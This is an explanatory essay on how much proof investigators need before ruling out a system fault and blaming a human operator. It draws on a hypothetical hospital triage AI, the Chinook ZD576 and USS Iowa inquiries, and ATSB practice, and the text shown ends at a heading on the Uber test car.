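# Standards of Proof for Ruling Out System Fault in AI Incidents

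## What it takes to rule out a system fault

When an operation that relied on an AI system ends in harm, investigators have to work out whether the system, its users or something else was responsible, often from incomplete records. The standard of proof determines how sure they must be that the system was not at fault before they blame a person. The question of where to set that standard is older than AI. The Royal Air Force faced it after a Chinook helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, and courts have faced it over computer records for decades. It now comes up wherever people act on an AI system's output, from hospital wards to military operations such as the strike at Minab in Iran.

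In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system that ranks waiting patients by urgency. One night a 58-year-old man comes in with back pain, and the system ranks him ninth of fourteen. The nurse on duty follows the ranking. Two hours later the man dies of a ruptured artery in the waiting room. The system logs its inputs, outputs, actions and internal states, but by the time anyone asks for the logs, the server has overwritten half of that night's entries. The surviving half contains no error message. A manager drafts a finding that the system was working normally and that the nurse should therefore have seen how ill the man was.

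This is an elimination argument, which infers one cause by ruling out the others. It depends on a full list of possible causes and good evidence against each one the investigator rules out. The manager considered two possible causes and had half the evidence on one of them.

### Cause, error and blame

The draft also runs together three questions: what caused the death, whether a person erred, and whether that person is to blame.

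If surgeons could not have saved the man even at the moment he arrived, neither the ranking nor the nurse caused his death, whatever mistakes anyone made. If he died because of the delay, the ranking, the nurse's decision and a thinly staffed shift may each be a contributing factor, meaning a condition that made the death more likely without being its only cause.

Human error is an act or omission by a person that fell short of what was intended or expected. If hospital protocol called for a second blood pressure reading after an hour and the nurse did not take it, she made an error. Negligence is an error that breaches a duty of care and therefore carries blame. A nurse alone with fourteen patients, whose managers had told her to trust the ranking, might have erred without being negligent.

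A system malfunctions when it departs from its specification. A system fault is anything in the system's design, data, behaviour or interface that made its output wrong for its purpose, whether or not the system malfunctioned. If the designers had specified that the software should treat a blank blood pressure field as a normal reading, and nobody had entered the man's blood pressure, the software would have followed its specification, logged no error, and put a dying man ninth. Even complete logs would have shown only that it had not malfunctioned.

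Ruling out a system fault would not prove that the nurse made an error either. The eight patients ahead of the man may have looked sicker based on everything anyone could have known at the time, in which case she was right to follow the list. A broken blood pressure cuff could have given both her and the software a false reading. Even if she did err, the system may also have been at fault, because both can contribute to the same death. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats operator error and hardware failure as triggers that typically stem from older problems in management and regulation or make them worse.

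### Standard, burden and presumption

The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before making a finding. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. A presumption is a fact that a court or board takes as true until someone produces evidence against it. These rules may matter little when the records are complete, but they can decide the case if half the logs are missing.

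Suppose the man's family sues the software company and has to prove a system fault, but the surviving logs neither show one nor rule one out. Lord Hoffmann explained the rule for such cases in *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 House of Lords case about taking children into care. A disputed fact either happened or it did not, he said, and "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened". If the side with the burden of proof fails to meet it, the court treats the fact as not having happened. So the family loses, and for the purposes of that lawsuit the system had no fault, although nobody has shown that it worked. A hospital that later used the judgment against the nurse, as proof that the software was sound, would be misreading it, because the family lost only for failing to prove a fault.

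A presumption that the computer worked takes effect earlier, because it requires the family to produce some evidence of a fault before the company has to answer. That evidence may have been in the overwritten half. A nurse facing criminal charges is also presumed innocent, which can conflict with the presumption that the computer worked.

Standards of proof can be ranked by how much certainty they require. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges assigned a percentage to each of six standards, four of which matter most here.

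| Standard | What it requires | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A specific, objective ground, more than a hunch | A brief police stop | 42.1% |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | More likely than not | Most civil claims | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | More than the civil standard, less than the criminal one | Some fraud cases, deportation, ending parental rights | 73.4% |
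| Beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that a reasonable person would act on | Criminal conviction | 90.1% |

The judges disagreed most about suspicion, the lowest standard, where their answers had a standard deviation of 22.5 points, compared with 5.4 for the balance of probabilities. Their average for suspicion also looks high, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Kansas v. Glover* that suspicion requires "considerably" less than the civil standard.

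The third rung, clear and convincing evidence, is largely American. In *Addington v. Texas*, a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. When a civil case threatens something more important, such as a defendant's reputation in a fraud claim, some American courts move part of the risk onto the accuser by requiring clear and convincing evidence. English judges have declined to do the same. In the 2008 care case, as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported, Baroness Hale said that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of its consequences should change the standard. On her view, a civil finding that would end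 a nurse's career must meet the same standard as one about an unpaid invoice.

Only the balance of probabilities has a settled number, anything above 50%. Courts have mostly refused to give a number for the higher standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* notes that writers assume 0.9 or 0.95 for reasonable doubt just for the sake of discussion. An appeal court in Washington, D.C. came close to a figure in 2004, when it reversed a robbery finding because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge, quoted in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". However, the research review *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reports that stricter standards reduced verdicts for plaintiffs when the instructions expressed them as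 probabilities, while verbal definitions alone did not have the intended effect.

What should fix the height of each rung is the cost of being wrong. The legal scholar John Kaplan worked this out in 1968 for criminal trials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula. A court should convict only if the probability of guilt is greater than

1 ÷ (1 + harm of acquitting a guilty person ÷ harm of convicting an innocent one).

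If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is nine times worse, it is 0.9. The hospital can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to switch the ranking system off while engineers examine it. Leaving a faulty system running could kill the next patient, while switching off a working one causes some delay. If the first mistake is nine times worse, a 10% chance of a fault is enough to justify switching the system off. On the same evidence, the hospital could therefore be right to switch it off and to blame nobody.

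The law sets one standard of proof for each class of case, although the formula, taken literally, would give every case its own threshold because the stakes always differ. One reason, drawn from Ronald Dworkin's work on rights, is that accused people are entitled to have the risk of wrongful conviction weighed consistently across defendants.

A high probability is not always enough, either. In a standard puzzle, a bus injures someone at night, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses in town. That is more than 50%, yet most lawyers would refuse a verdict against Blue Bus. One explanation is that the figure would be the same whichever company's bus was involved. A vendor's statement that its software ranks 99% of patients correctly has the same weakness on its own, because it would be true whether or not the software failed this man.

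### Four kinds of inquiry

The man's death could set off four inquiries, each with its own purpose and its own powers.

A safety investigation is meant to prevent a recurrence. Its model is Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, which the Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Investigations* (2024) quotes: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Governments often separate investigators from those who enforce the rules. In American aviation, as *Sources of Failure* describes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. The law also bars litigants from using the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits over the same accident. Safety investigations produce recommendations. Because investigators don't have to rule against anyone, they can list several contributing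 factors or report that they could not determine the cause.

A disciplinary board decides whether a person met the standards of an employer, a profession or a military service, and it can take away a job, a licence or a rank. In an AI case, the board can call a nurse to explain her actions, but it usually has no power over engineers at an outside software company. It is therefore likely to learn far more about the nurse's mistakes than the engineers'.

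Courts can order both sides to hand over documents, can impose damages or prison, and must reach a result however poor the evidence. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a society that values each person's good name should not condemn anyone for a crime while reasonable doubt remains. A coroner's inquest is also a court proceeding, but its purpose is closer to that of a safety investigation. In *R (on the application of Maughan)* (2020), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that inquests in England and Wales should use the balance of probabilities even for a conclusion of unlawful killing, because an inquest is not a criminal proceeding. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that the 2013 rules for inquests had given the criminal standard statutory force for such verdicts and that only Parliament could remove it. An inquest jury can therefore record an unlawful killing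 on evidence too weak to convict anyone.

The last kind is the company post-mortem, in which the hospital or the vendor reviews its own conduct. Its staff have the best access to the records, set their own standard of proof, and need not publish anything. They can fix the software, or retrain or dismiss people. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety describes an internal review that went wrong after a worker fell through a gap in a floor during repairs to a boiler building. The review assumed that he had missed the hole because he was not wearing his prescription glasses, and it recommended disciplining him. An external investigation disproved that assumption and found conflicting procedures, gaps in the risk assessment, and supervisors with so much paperwork that they had little time to supervise.

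### Why the logs are incomplete

The hospital lost its logs because a server reused the space. Most gaps have causes about as ordinary as that.

Some events never enter a log. The software may record the ranking but not what the nurse saw on her screen or why she accepted it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that organisations asked to document human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart, though the useful evidence would be a named reviewer and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Legislation may not close the gap. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues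 that the Act gives investigators a way to obtain the logs without settling what the logs must contain.

Overwriting logs is often lawful. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that systems that triage emergency patients fall under the Act's high-risk rules, but according to the compliance company Validaitor (2026), those rules do not apply to them until 2 December 2027. From then on, the hospital will have to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). If a family first consults a lawyer in the seventh month, the logs may already be gone.

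Accidents also destroy records. A drone that stores its only log on board can lose it in the crash. Other logs survive, but their holders withhold them, citing trade secrets, patient privacy or military classification. The AI Act lets police forces leave sensitive operational data out of their incident reports.

The most awkward gap arises when the party under suspicion also keeps the logs. The AI Act requires an organisation to keep only the logs under its control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching duty for the provider, the company that supplies the system. The hospital might therefore hold the record of what the nurse saw while the provider holds the record of what the model computed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers have information, such as a model's written chain of reasoning, that others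 who report incidents lack. Aviation has long had a similar problem, because the National Transportation Safety Board relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, and a RAND report quoted in *Sources of Failure* warned that they are also likely defendants in the lawsuits that follow. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it tells the authorities. This rule offers some protection, but it cannot restore log entries that a server has already overwritten.

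Someone still has to decide whether to blame the nurse, and there are five main positions on how to do so. The strictest is that nobody should blame her while any doubt remains about the system. Many accident investigators would instead name the most probable cause and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Courts that presume a computer worked would require her to produce evidence that this one did not. Others would put the burden of proof on whoever holds the records, here the hospital and the vendor, and count any gaps in those records against them. Safety scientists tend to think that even if investigators prove the nurse made an error, they should ask why she made it.

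## The view that people should be blamed only when no doubt remains

In 1983 the Royal Air Force wrote the strictest of these positions into its flight safety manual. A board of inquiry could find aircrew who had died in an accident negligent only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A dispute over what those words meant began with a helicopter crash in 1994 and lasted 17 years.

### The crash and the evidence

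On 2 June 1994 Chinook ZD576 left Northern Ireland for a base near Inverness, carrying a crew of four and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community. Seventeen minutes later it hit a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in south-west Scotland, killing everyone on board. The pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper (the captain) and Richard Cook, both flew for the special forces and had no record of recklessness.

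Boeing had recently rebuilt the helicopter to the new HC-2 standard, in which a digital system, FADEC, controlled the engines. ZD576 had flown 57 hours since the upgrade and had reached Northern Ireland two days before the crash. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent re-examination of the case, describes the HC-2's troubled introduction. Test engineers at Boscombe Down, the military's aircraft testing establishment, could not verify the FADEC software and would not support the HC-2's release. The squadrons received it anyway, with limits on weight and on flying in icing conditions. Engines surged or shut down without any command from the crew, and warning lights came on for failures that had not happened. Shortly before the crash, Boscombe Down stopped flying the HC-2. Tapper felt unprepared to fly it and asked for its delivery to be delayed,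 but his superiors refused.

ZD576 carried neither a cockpit voice recorder nor a flight data recorder, and the impacts and a fire ruined much of the wreckage. The best evidence came from the memory of a navigation computer, which was not designed as a recorder. It showed that the crew had switched to their second waypoint, far to the north, when they were 0.81 nautical miles short of the first, near the Mull's lighthouse. It also gave a height of 468 feet, plus or minus 50, about 15 to 18 seconds before the power failed. After the switch, the display should have indicated a left turn, but the helicopter kept going towards the Mull.

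Boeing simulated the final seconds and got its best match with an airspeed of 150 knots and a climb of 1,000 feet a minute, followed by a sharp nose-up flare just before impact. Even this match was doubtful, according to a speech by Lord Jauncey, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into the case. He said in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that a special forces pilot could not reproduce that climb at that speed, and that a simulation run for one of the officers who blamed the pilots reached only 650 feet a minute.

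A. N. Cable, the civil accident inspector who examined the wreckage, had never run a longer or more intensive investigation than this one. He found that both engines had been working normally and saw no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly in a radar altimeter. But he wrote that "the pre-impact serviceability of the aircraft could not be positively verified". Most of the inserts that held parts of the flight controls to their mountings had come loose. This had happened on ZD576 before, and a loose insert could jam the controls. Cable could not tell whether the inserts had detached before the crash or because of it. He thought he would probably have found a relevant malfunction if there had been one, but he could not be certain.

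### How the findings changed

The three-man Board of Inquiry, under Wing Commander Andrew Pulford, reported in February 1995. It described three possible scenarios and judged it most probable that the crew had selected too slow a climb to clear the hill. It found nobody negligent. Its first draft did not mention human failings because the members thought they had too little evidence. After Air Vice Marshal John Day and his staff made their dissatisfaction clear at a briefing, the Board added that Tapper had probably made an error of judgement, but that it would be wrong to criticise him on the available evidence. Pulford later regretted the addition.

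Under RAF procedure the report then went up the chain of command. Day, who had no evidence beyond the Board's, found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree", and his superior, Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten, agreed.

Sir Stephen Young, a Scottish sheriff, was the first outsider to look at the case. In 1996 he held a Fatal Accident Inquiry, the Scottish counterpart of an inquest. He only had to apply the balance of probabilities, but after 18 days of hearings he still could not find that the Board's most probable cause was the actual cause, and he thought the Board had made a speculative leap to reach it. The Commons Defence Committee took no position in 1998. Two years later the Public Accounts Committee rejected the negligence finding, on the ground that the officers had reached it for want of any other explanation. The officers were arguing by elimination, so the causes they had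 to rule out included a malfunction that left no trace.

Jauncey's committee unanimously rejected the finding in 2002. The Ministry of Defence stood by it, saying it would reconsider if someone produced new evidence. That didn't address the critics' main objection, which was to what Day and Wratten had inferred from the old evidence. In 2010 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, asked the former Scottish judge Lord Philip and three senior politicians to review the case. In July 2011 they recommended setting the finding aside, and it was overturned.

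### What "absolutely no doubt whatsoever" requires

The 2011 panel based its decision on what the rule required. It stayed out of the technical dispute and did not find that the helicopter, ZD576, had malfunctioned. It accepted that the aircraft may very well have been in working order.

Philip and colleagues read the test as objective. An officer had to ask whether any doubt existed, and his own sincere certainty was not enough. Otherwise nobody could ever challenge a finding. He also had to respect any doubt he knew of, even if he did not share it. The Board had declined to find negligence because it had rational doubts about what had happened, so Day and Wratten had no power to overrule it.

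Gaps in the evidence could not count against the crew either. Air Commodore D. J. Hine, who wrote the rule, had told the Lords that boards were "very wrong to fill in the gaps to support the most probable cause". A board could name a probable cause from incomplete evidence, but it could not assume that a missing voice recording would have confirmed it. In the panel's view, Day and Wratten had made a similar assumption. Nobody knew what the pilots had said to each other, whether they had disagreed, or what part each had played. The two officers had filled that gap by relying on the pilots' shared responsibility for the aircraft, which amounted to presuming both pilots negligent.

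The pilots also did not have to disprove anything. Day had dismissed the alternative scenarios because he thought none was likely to have stopped such an experienced crew from flying safely. Lord Ackner, a retired law lord, objected that this put the burden of proof on the dead men and relied on probabilities, when the manual required certainty.

The panel also treated the rule as stricter than the criminal standard. A jury may disregard fanciful doubts, but under this rule a speculative doubt or a hypothesis with no evidence behind it could be enough to prevent blame. The only doubts that did not count were those no sensible decision-maker would entertain.

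This extreme rule makes more sense given its history. In the early 1980s Hine led a working party on complaints that boards blamed aircrew too readily on thin evidence. One senior officer warned it that crews in failing aircraft were staying in the cockpit too long to try to fix the problem, because they expected to be found negligent if they ejected. The working party wanted to take accident investigation away from the commanders responsible for the flying. Those commanders resisted, but the new standard of proof survived.

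The no-doubt standard applied only to dead aircrew because they could not defend themselves and had no representative or appeal. Living aircrew could have a lawyer, question witnesses and ask the board to take further evidence, and the case against them had to be proved again in any disciplinary proceedings. Lawyers for a group of the families and their supporters added that a crew's death removes evidence and that blaming the dead serves no disciplinary purpose.

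John Kaplan's formula for setting a threshold leads to a similar conclusion. Failing to blame a negligent pilot who is dead does little harm, because nobody could have retrained, grounded or punished him. Wrongly blaming a dead pilot still ruins his name. As the harm from failing to blame shrinks towards zero relative to the harm from wrongly blaming, the required probability rises towards 1.

### The reviewing officers' case

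Day and Wratten thought they could find the pilots negligent without knowing why they had flown into the hill. In their view, the pilots had already been negligent by the time of the waypoint change. The helicopter was flying low and fast towards cloud-covered high ground. The rules for visual flight required 5.5 kilometres of visibility at speeds above 140 knots. A crew that lost sight of the surface had to climb at once to a safe altitude, which over the Mull was 2,400 feet. The pilots could have slowed down, turned away or climbed hard, but they did none of these. Day thought that if they had cleared the hill, they would still have been negligent and would simply have "got away with it".

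On this argument, a malfunction in the last few seconds hardly matters. Both officers conceded to the Lords that they could not exclude a control jam, but the ministry argued that negligence need not be the only cause of a crash, so a later jam would not cancel the earlier negligence. The jam theory was also weak because, if the final flare was the crew pulling up, the jam must have cleared itself by then and left no trace.

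They also objected to the test. When the 2011 panel put Cable's caveats to him, Day replied that every accident report contains such caveats because something is always missing from the wreckage. If they were enough to create doubt, he said, "no deceased aircrew could ever be found negligent". An RAF lawyer had told him in 1995 that the standard must be one that somebody could meet. The ministry later proposed making the test workable by counting honest doubts and disregarding implausible conjecture.

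The waypoint argument is the better of the two, but it depends on how fast the helicopter was going and what the pilots could see when they changed the waypoint, and nobody knows either. A yachtsman, the only witness who saw ZD576 over the water, saw it flying level below the cloud. Jauncey's committee thought the crew had probably seen the shoreline and changed the waypoint because they meant to follow the coast north in clear air. They could still have slowed down to make a much tighter turn. On this account, they had broken no rule when they changed the waypoint, and something, possibly the loose inserts, then stopped them from turning.

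None of that proves a jam, but a jam would fit the recovered data without any negligence. Day and Wratten had ruled it out by treating inferences about visibility and control as facts. They also refused to consider why two careful pilots would act against their training, because they regarded that as speculation. Philip and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because if such behaviour was out of character, that was a reason to doubt that it had happened.

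The objection that nobody could meet the standard is harder to answer. Hine gave examples of cases where a board might find gross negligence, and a cockpit recording of two pilots agreeing to ignore the cloud would presumably be enough. But Day was largely right about crashes without recorders. The panel's exception for doubts that no sensible person would hold also looks a lot like the ministry's distinction between honest doubt and conjecture, which the panel had rejected.

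The more convincing reply is that little is lost if boards can almost never blame the dead. Both officers agreed that such findings had little point, and said they made this one because the regulations required them to address the question. Wratten worried that the public would see anything less as a whitewash, but that concerns the RAF's reputation and has no bearing on what the pilots did. The finding might also have failed a less strict test. The sheriff could not establish that the Board's version of events was even more likely than not, although he did not rule on whether the crew were already negligent at the waypoint change.

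### The explosion on the USS Iowa

The US Navy withdrew a similar finding that it had made under a lower standard of proof. On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors, including Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the turret's centre gun. Investigators tested and ruled out the accidental causes they could think of, and concluded that Hartwig had most probably put a detonator between the bags of powder. The Navy's most senior officer endorsed this conclusion on the balance of probabilities.

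The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-029-4*, the Navy's own account of the case, shows that the evidence against Hartwig was weak. He had taken out a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary, but had done so more than two years earlier. Another sailor implicated him under intense questioning and then recanted. The Navy believed that residue in the gun barrel came from an electronic timer, but the FBI thought it probably came from a solvent. Much of the debris had gone overboard without being recorded before the lead investigator arrived.

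Congress's audit office, the GAO, brought in Sandia National Laboratories to check the Navy's investigation. By then the Navy was arguing that a chemical detonator had caused the explosion. In his Senate testimony, *Battleships*, Conahan (1990) reported that calcium and chlorine, two elements of the supposed detonator, were readily detectable in other turrets and on other battleships. Sandia also suspected that the gun's crew, whose rammerman had never done a live firing, had rammed the powder in too far and too fast. The Navy had dismissed that possibility after tests with bags that held mostly wooden pellets. On 24 May 1990, the day before Conahan testified, real powder exploded in the 18th of Sandia's drop tests.

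After the Navy reopened its inquiry, Admiral Frank Kelso announced in October 1991 that "the exact cause cannot be determined" and that there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991). He offered Hartwig's family his regrets but did not accept that the explosion had been an accident, and he maintained that nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. The GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991) reported that Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove a deliberate act.

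As in the Chinook case, the finding against a dead man was set aside while the cause remained undetermined. But Kelso used a standard well short of certainty, and he had new physical evidence from Sandia that a cause the Navy had ruled out was possible. The Iowa case is therefore a good argument against blaming people by elimination, but a much weaker one for requiring absolute certainty.

### The 1997 ban and the missing documents

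Hine's rule made it harder for boards to find dead aircrew negligent, but boards still had to record an opinion on the question. In 1986 W. H. Tench, a former head of the civil Air Accidents Investigation Branch, advised the ministry to drop it. He argued that assessing negligence did nothing to establish the cause of an accident or prevent another, and that witnesses were less open when they feared blame. If a board came across a possible breach of discipline, it could tell the disciplinary authorities and continue its own work.

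Ministers took this advice in 1997, partly because of the Chinook controversy, and barred boards of inquiry from attributing blame or negligence in cases of unnatural death or serious injury. This went further than the old rule, because a board could no longer blame anyone in these cases, however certain it was. The finding against Tapper and Cook still stood for another 14 years.

Both approaches can protect people without revealing much about the machine. The 2011 panel needed only a doubt to clear the pilots, so it did not have to decide whether the HC-2 had been fit to fly. Fox now says the panel may have worked from incomplete information. In a June 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, reported in Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash* (2026), he wrote that "vital information may have been withheld from ministers and parliament". He cited airworthiness warnings going back to 1988 and a legal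 dispute between the ministry and the engine's manufacturer over the quality of the FADEC software. The Chinook Justice Campaign's *Former Defence Secretary says he and his official 2011 Chinook crash review* (2026), a statement from a group of victims' families, quotes a panel member as telling Fox that new material suggested the ministry's information on airworthiness "was not correct".

These remain allegations, and the ministry would not comment during the families' legal action against it. Some of the story was already public, since the panel knew in 2011 that Boscombe Down could not verify the software and had stopped flying the type. If true, the allegations strengthen the case for clearing the two pilots. They would also mean that several inquiries concentrated on the pilots' conduct while the ministry withheld evidence about their aircraft.

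The families have not obtained an independent inquiry. In July 2026 a High Court judge refused to let them challenge the ministry over its failure to set one up, according to STV News' *Legal challenge over 1994 Chinook crash thrown out by High Court judge*. Forces News reported that he saw no "cogent grounds" for allowing a claim more than 14 years after the Review. BBC News' *Chinook crash families call for release of 100-year sealed file* noted that the ministry has sealed some documents until 2094. Baker (2026) reported in *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM* that by late September the families expected the ministry to present Parliament with an internal review of its own conduct, and that they wanted a judge-led review instead.

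### Operators who are still alive

The nurse whose patient died in the waiting room can tell a disciplinary board what was on her screen, how busy she was and why she followed the ranking. The main reason for the RAF's rule therefore doesn't apply to her own conduct. Kaplan's formula also gives a lower threshold for her than for a dead pilot, because a board that wrongly clears a careless nurse sends her back to the ward. Requiring absolute certainty about everything she did would protect her but put later patients at risk.

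She can say little more about the software than Tapper and Cook could say about their flight controls. She does not know how it treated a blank blood pressure field. A right to question witnesses helps her little if the board cannot call the vendor's engineers and the hospital has overwritten the logs. The Chinook families have a similar complaint. "The state holds the records, the families live with the consequences," their solicitor said after the July ruling, according to Sky News' *Legal challenge over fatal 1994 RAF Chinook crash thrown out* (2026).

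Two parts of the 2011 reading therefore also apply to her. The board should not assume that the missing logs would have shown sound software, and it should not make her prove a fault she cannot investigate. The case for letting any speculative doubt clear her is much weaker, because it relied on the fact that the pilots had no chance to answer and that disciplining the dead is pointless. Unlike theirs, her disadvantage can sometimes be corrected. If the vendor still has its half of the records, the board can ask for them and let her and an independent expert examine them before it decides.

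## The view that investigators should name the most probable cause

Civil accident investigators regularly name causes they cannot prove. Their purpose is to prevent the next accident, and waiting for certainty leaves the hazard in place. Suppose a hospital's triage software ranked a dying man ninth, probably because it read a blank blood pressure field as normal. Other hospitals using the software need to know this now, even if half of that night's logs are gone.

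A Royal Australian Air Force board of inquiry reasoned this way in 2001, when it examined whether the chemicals used to reseal F-111 fuel tanks had made maintenance workers ill. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), the board noted that scientists and criminal courts use standards that strongly favour finding a connection unproven. It thought such a finding would weaken its safety recommendations, so it chose the balance of probabilities.

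A low standard of proof can also reduce safety. If investigators name the wrong cause, engineers may replace a sound part and leave the dangerous one in service. Investigators therefore need better evidence to name a cause than to take a precaution, and they need not do both at once. ATSB investigators look for urgent hazards throughout an inquiry and can warn an operator before they finish their report.

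### Finding causes without assigning blame

*Annex 13* (2024), the current edition from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, still contains the rule against apportioning blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings about blame must be separate from the investigation.

Investigators must still look for causes, because the Annex's definition of an investigation includes "the determination of causes". Under ICAO guidance quoted by the ATSB, they were not to withhold a cause merely because readers might infer blame from it. They were to state a cause outright when they were certain of it, and to add a word such as "probable" or "likely" when they were only reasonably sure.

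In the United States, federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Its investigators' manual, quoted in a RAND study from 2000, defined a probable cause as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur". The definition gave no percentage. RAND's researchers found that the more public attention an accident attracted, the more certainty people inside and outside the NTSB demanded, at times approaching proof beyond reasonable doubt.

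"Most probably" is also ambiguous. If investigators give three explanations a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right, the first is the most probable cause but is still more likely to be wrong than right. The Chinook Board's "most probable cause" was open to the same doubt. The scale of approved probability terms for ATSB investigators leaves out "the most likely explanation" because the phrase only compares explanations with each other.

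### How the ATSB tests a possible cause

The ATSB avoids the word "cause", which lawyers associate with liability, and looks for contributing factors. A factor qualifies if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. It also qualifies if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it.

Investigators start by testing whether the factor existed. In the hospital case, they would ask whether the software treated a blank field as a normal reading. They look for the factor's effects, its possible causes, and earlier examples. The vendor's code might settle the question even without the missing logs.

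Investigators then test whether the factor had an influence by asking whether the man would have ranked higher if the software had flagged the blank field. They consider timing, plausibility, past cases, the assumptions the explanation needs, and other explanations that fit the evidence. If he probably would have ranked higher, the blank field was a contributing factor.

A factor that existed but fails the influence test can still matter. After a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, ATSB investigators judged that the runway's lack of grooves had not contributed to the accident, but they reported it because it could endanger other flights. The ATSB's test for importance ranks hazards by the risk they pose to future operations, whether or not they contributed to the accident.

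For every key finding, investigators fill in a table that lists each piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They treat the finding as unproven until the whole pattern of evidence supports it. They also ask what evidence they would expect to see if the finding were true, and whether any of it is missing.

To keep their wording consistent, they borrow a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC):

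| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely, or probable | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

The boundaries are approximate, and investigators choose a term by judgement. If they have too little evidence to estimate a probability, they have to say so rather than use one of the lower terms. A hospital manager following this rule could not call a software fault "unlikely" just because the surviving half of the logs contained no error message.

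The ATSB applied this discipline after a commuter aircraft crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, killing all 15 people on board. It had no usable recording of the pilots' conversation. The ATSB acknowledges that many experts may have thought poor teamwork in the cockpit probably contributed, but it declined to make that finding without better evidence about this flight. The 2011 Chinook panel also refused to guess what two dead pilots had said to each other, but it applied a far stricter standard. Investigators can evidently refuse to guess without requiring absolute certainty.

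### Why the threshold is two in three

The ATSB chose its threshold after its predecessor tried a stricter one. For years Australian air accident investigators listed only "significant factors", which they generally took to mean factors with a certain or nearly certain connection to the accident. Events closest to an accident are usually the easiest to prove, so under this standard most reports named technical problems and pilots' actions, and few named problems in organisations.

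A high standard of proof may not protect operators. Investigators can easily establish that the nurse followed the ranking, but it is much harder to show that thin staffing or poor testing by the vendor shaped what happened. If they demand near certainty about every factor, the nurse's decision may be the only factor left in the report. The RAF's rule avoided this problem because it applied only to findings of negligence.

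A threshold of 50% would have had the opposite drawback of including factors that many readers would consider only weakly connected to the accident. The ATSB compromised on "probable", which it first defined as 75% or more. In 2007 it changed the definition to more than 66% to match the IPCC, a difference it thought hardly mattered in practice. It compares the resulting standard to the American standard of clear and convincing evidence.

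The threshold applies to each link in a chain, which makes it less demanding than it looks. The ATSB gives the example of a ship that runs aground after a tired first mate makes a mistake. Suppose there is a 67% chance that the shift roster caused his fatigue, and a 67% chance that fatigue caused the mistake. If the roster could have affected him only through fatigue, the chance that it led to the mistake is

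0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45.

A third link of the same strength would reduce the figure to 0.30, while two links at 90% would give 0.81. The roster can therefore be a contributing factor even if the mistake would probably have happened without it. The ATSB accepts this because changing a bad roster could prevent many other accidents. But a family suing the shipping company could not rely on such a finding, because a court would ask whether the roster had probably caused their own loss.

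At the inquest into the Lockhart River crash, Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), argued that 66% was too low to identify causes reliably. The coroner thought the figure implied a precision that nobody could achieve about human behaviour. He also preferred the Briginshaw principle, under which Australian courts expect stronger evidence for graver findings.

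The ATSB answered that the percentage only showed what it meant by "probable", and that applying a 50% standard takes just as much judgement. This seems right. It also rejected a general sliding scale, because investigators would then need more evidence to report the same pilot mistake after a fatal crash than after a harmless incident, which would distort the statistics they use to spot trends. The ATSB is more cautious in extreme cases, such as suspected suicide or sabotage, and regards a parallel investigation by the police or another agency as the proper way to examine them.

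The argument against a sliding scale holds only if the finding does little harm to the person concerned. Australian law offers some protection, since ATSB reports cannot name individuals or be used in civil or criminal proceedings.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

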